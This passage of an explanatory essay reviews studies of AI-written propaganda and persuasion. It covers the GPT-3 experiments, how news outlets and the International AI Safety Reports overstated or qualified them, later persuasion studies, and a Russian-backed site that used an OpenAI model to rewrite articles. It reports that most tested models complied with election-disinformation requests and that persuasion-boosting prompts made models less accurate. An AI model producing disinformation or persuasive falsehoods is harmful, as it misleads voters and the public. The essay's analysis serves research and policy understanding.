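So a newer model may well achieve at least 83% against the same six articles, but propaganda's effect on the public could be smaller than the 19-point rise. The survey also did not test how propagandists themselves use AI, which *Generative propaganda* later examined using articles from a real state-backed campaign.

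### From "nearly" to "just as persuasive"

CSET, where Goldstein works, accurately reported that people who read GPT-3's propaganda were "nearly as persuaded" as those who read the real articles. The word "nearly" also appears in the paper's conclusion.

Headlines often dropped the word "almost". News Arena India's *AI-generated propaganda as effective as real propaganda* (2024) omits it from the title but has "almost as effective" in the first sentence. Washington Monthly, which covered a preview of the research in 2023, wrote "as persuasive as" in a photo caption and "almost as persuasive" in the article. It also reported that the real propaganda persuaded about half of the respondents. About half of the people who read the propaganda did agree with its claims, but the control group suggests that half of those would have agreed without reading it.

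Vice's *AI-Generated Propaganda Is Just as Persuasive as the Real Thing* correctly gives the figures of 47.4% and 43.5% below its headline. But it wrongly reports that GPT-3 outperformed the originals once the researchers had corrected the examples and supplied the thesis statement. With those changes, GPT-3 was still one percentage point behind. It did better than the originals only when the researchers kept the best of three articles, a step Vice doesn't mention.

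Inquirer.net's *AI propaganda as effective as the real thing* makes a worse mistake by reporting that, according to the paper, many covert foreign campaigns came from GPT-3. The researchers generated the GPT-3 articles themselves and compared them with articles from the campaigns, which people had written.

Stanford's own publications made stronger claims than most of the press. Stanford HAI opened its article by calling AI propaganda "more effective" than the human kind, "with a bit of prodding". It attributed the nearly 53% figure to editing the prompts and discarding articles that missed the point, but the figure comes from keeping the highest-scoring articles. Goldstein and colleagues explain in their policy brief that people selected the most persuasive articles. In the summary, they nevertheless call the human-assisted articles "just as persuasive or even more persuasive" than real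 propaganda, and "even more" is based on comparing GPT-3's best articles with unselected human ones.

Goldstein also dropped the "nearly" when he spoke to Hanks, saying that language models can write text "as persuasive as" real covert propaganda. In the same interview he warned against assuming that a campaign works just because it uses AI. He said the impact is limited if a model writes realistic articles for a news site that nobody visits.

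## Do the findings support warnings about AI disinformation?

The findings support only part of the argument behind the warnings. Even GPT-3 could write false tweets that people took for human ones, and propaganda that was nearly as persuasive as real propaganda. But the warnings also depend on propagandists using AI to publish much more, and on people reading that material and changing their beliefs or votes because of it. One Russian-backed website did publish more after it adopted AI. There is much less evidence about whether people read such material or whether it changes how they vote.

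### The steps of the argument

The argument usually runs like this:

1. AI text is as good as human text. Readers can't tell the two apart, or they find AI text about as credible or persuasive.
2. AI text is much cheaper.
3. Propagandists will therefore produce more of it.
4. The additional text will reach people.
5. It will change enough beliefs or votes to matter.

Spitale's and Goldstein's studies both bear on step 1. Goldstein's also bears on part of step 5, under survey conditions. Neither team measured costs, output or readership.

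AI propaganda does no additional harm just by being as persuasive as human propaganda. Suppose the government that wants people to distrust the desalination plant replaces its writer with GPT-3 but publishes the same number of articles for the same readers. The townspeople would be no more misled, and slightly less if GPT-3 had 83% of the writer's effect. The additional harm comes from more articles that people read, or from groups that could never afford writers. Whether GPT-3 had 83% or 100% of the human effect therefore matters less than steps 2 to 4.

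### How the International AI Safety Reports use the two studies

The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses both studies fairly carefully. The experts cite Spitale's team, among others, for the finding that people often can't tell AI text from human text. They don't repeat the claim that people believe AI falsehoods more than human ones. They cite Goldstein's team when they say AI content is as persuasive as human content, "at least under experimental settings", and add that researchers have not studied real-world effects enough. "Nearly as persuasive" would describe Goldstein's result better.

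A diagram in the report shows the stages between wanting to manipulate the public and having an effect on society. There is strong evidence that AI can generate the content, but little evidence about the later stages. The experts attribute this shortage to gaps in research and don't treat it as proof that such campaigns fail.

The experts are less careful with Bashardoust's study, in which people rated GPT-4's false statements as less accurate than those written by humans but were about equally willing to share them. The experts conclude that fabricated content of either kind "can easily go viral". But respondents were willing to share only about 12% of it, and a survey can't show how widely a post would spread.

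Bengio also reports that nearly 99% of respondents failed to identify AI-generated fake news at least once. A figure this high would be expected from the average error rate. Respondents accepted 36.3% of GPT-4's statements, and someone with that error rate has a 99% chance of making at least one mistake in ten. The same calculation for the human-written statements gives 99.9%.

The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses both GPT-3 studies to support stronger claims. It cites Spitale's study among eight as evidence that AI is at least as convincing as non-expert humans, in a passage about changing people's beliefs, which Spitale's team didn't measure. It cites Goldstein's among three as evidence that AI can match human experts at writing static text, which people read without a conversation. But Goldstein's team compared GPT-3 with covert propagandists, who weren't necessarily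 skilled writers.

The 2026 report also has a table of effects from seven experiments. The row on political propaganda cites Goldstein's paper and lists 8,221 participants and a rise in agreement of 21.2 percentage points for AI propaganda and 23 for human propaganda. The AI figure excludes the two GPT-3 articles that didn't make the intended point; with them, the rise was 19.1 points. The table doesn't mention the exclusion or name the model.

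The two-point difference hardly affects the argument. The missing model name matters more, because policymakers could mistake a 2021 result for a measure of current AI.

### What newer models add

A study of newer models confirmed that readers struggle to recognise AI text. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, tested 13 models on British election disinformation, including false voting dates for particular areas and invented scandals about members of parliament. In experiments with 2,340 people, participants failed more than half the time to recognise text as AI-written for almost all the models released since 2022. Most models complied with requests for disinformation, and the few that refused also refused harmless requests about elections.

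A single text by a newer model seems about as persuasive as one by a human writer. The 2026 report's table also includes research on policy messages with 25,982 participants, in which AI messages raised agreement by 9 points and human ones by 8. According to Williams and colleagues, this research covered 24 models, and the larger ones were only marginally more persuasive. Their advantage came from being better at staying coherent and on topic. That fits Goldstein's result, in which two articles that missed the point accounted for about half of GPT-3's shortfall.

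AI has a clearer advantage in conversation, which neither GPT-3 study tested. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after talking to a model that tried to persuade them of it. Others read a 200-word AI message instead. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, a difference of about three to three and a half points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Goldstein's survey couldn't show whether persuasion lasted.

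Those percentages imply that the written messages moved opinion by about seven points. GPT-3's propaganda moved it by 19, although GPT-4.5 is a far more capable model. But one team averaged ratings on a 100-point scale, while the other counted people who agreed. British participants had probably also thought more about British politics than Americans had about whether Saudi Arabia would pay for a border wall. Comparing effect sizes across the studies is therefore a poor way to tell which model is more persuasive.

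The most effective instruction in the 2025 experiments was to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could. But the researchers also checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. A campaigner who used these methods could therefore spread falsehoods without asking the model for them.

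The researchers also generated at least twelve possible replies at each turn and had a second model, trained on earlier conversations, pick the one most likely to persuade. This automates the kind of selection that Goldstein's team did by hand. Selecting replies this way raised the effect of one small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, at least as high as that of a version of GPT-4o. Propagandists could run such a model on their own computers, where no AI company would see what they were doing.

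A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled humans. The experiments used models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first experiment, AI moved opinion on British policy by about 13 points. Ordinary people moved it by 5, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7, and elite debaters by 8. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and were competing for bonuses of up to £1,000.

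AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had practised against it (a difference of 0.0 points, plausibly up to about 1.7 either way).

That advantage should shrink in a propaganda article, since a human writer has the same 300 words and can spend hours on them. It would matter most to an operation that argues with people one at a time, in comments or private messages. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so its effects go beyond survey answers. But the participants had signed up for these conversations, and the studies didn't test state propaganda.

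### What one Russian-backed site did with AI

AI probably makes propaganda cheaper. Bengio cites an estimate that language models can cut the cost of generating content by up to 70%. Williams and colleagues say that Russia's Internet Research Agency used a team of 400 people for the 2016 US election, who published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak.

It is harder to observe whether propagandists then publish more, because they rarely announce when they start using AI. In *Generative propaganda*, Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett and colleagues could date the change at DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its operators had been copying articles, mostly from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September 2023 they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox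 News and Russian state media.

The operators revealed that they were using a language model by publishing some of its notes. They included a note that the article was critical of US support for the war in Ukraine and took a cynical tone towards the government and NATO. An article from the first day named the model as GPT-3.

After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during an earlier busy period. The researchers chose that period because output had dropped in the two months before the change, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase. The site also covered a wider range of topics, since the operators could now take an ordinary news story and add the slant they wanted. The researchers can't rule out that something else in the operation changed at the same time.

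They then surveyed 880 Americans, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after. Both sets were persuasive. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

This looks like Goldstein's result outside the laboratory, but the older articles were mostly copies, so GPT-3 was being compared with the journalists and commentators whose work the operators had taken. AI also wasn't replacing expensive writers, because copying was already nearly free. The operators gained text that had the slant they wanted and that a search wouldn't trace to another site.

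The researchers think the AI articles served mainly to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper, so that its invented stories would seem more believable. One of those stories falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Experiments like Goldstein's would not measure the effect of using AI this way, because they test only whether an article persuades people of its own claim.

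### Is writing or distribution the bottleneck?

The main dispute is about step 4. Some researchers think that cheap, convincing text will greatly increase the reach of propaganda. Others think that propagandists have always been able to produce enough text and that their real difficulty is finding an audience. Bengio cites Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton researchers who also worked on the report, for the second view.

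The sceptics can point to a review of 99 studies of fake news, also cited in the 2025 report. Only eight of the studies tried to measure direct effects. They generally found that people consumed little fake news and that particular groups consumed most of it. If those groups already have more than they can read, additional articles will mostly replace others they would have read.

Evidence from real campaigns also favours the sceptics so far. Bengio and colleagues write that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it, and that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. They also cite two OpenAI reports, from 2024 and 2025, which found little evidence that people widely shared content from influence operations that used OpenAI's models.

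Such figures could miss a lot, however. If people can't recognise AI text, the 1% is probably too low. OpenAI can investigate only the operations it catches using its services, so its reports won't include propagandists who run open-source models.

Distribution also requires text, which gives those who worry more about cost and volume a good reply to the distribution argument. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency posted through 470 pages, accounts and groups, and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. People had to write the profiles, posts and replies that made those accounts look real. Williams and colleagues tested models on writing all of these, as well as news articles. Older operations often pasted the same message into many accounts, which made them easy to detect, but a model can word every message differently.

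Better models could also weaken the sceptics' case. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. But two versions of GPT-4o, which they thought were the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after initial training. Models could therefore become more persuasive without becoming much larger. And according to the 2026 debating study by Hackenburg and colleagues, covert operations reportedly already use AI to converse with the public, where its advantage over humans is greatest.

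Even so, a fake account starts without followers, and social media companies can limit its reach however fluent its posts are. The sceptics have the stronger case on articles published by obscure websites, but their case is weaker on fake accounts and conversations, where AI helps to find and keep an audience.

Readership data could help settle the dispute. *Generative propaganda* measured how much DC Weekly published, not how many people read it. If readership stayed flat while output more than doubled, those who stress volume would have to explain what the extra articles achieved. Sceptics should change their minds if campaigns that adopt AI gain readers without spending more on promotion, while similar campaigns without AI do not.

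Besides collecting readership data, researchers testing step 5 would have to compare the beliefs or votes of people who encountered a campaign with those of similar people who didn't. It is hard to set this up as an experiment, because a realistic one would mean trying to manipulate people without their knowledge.
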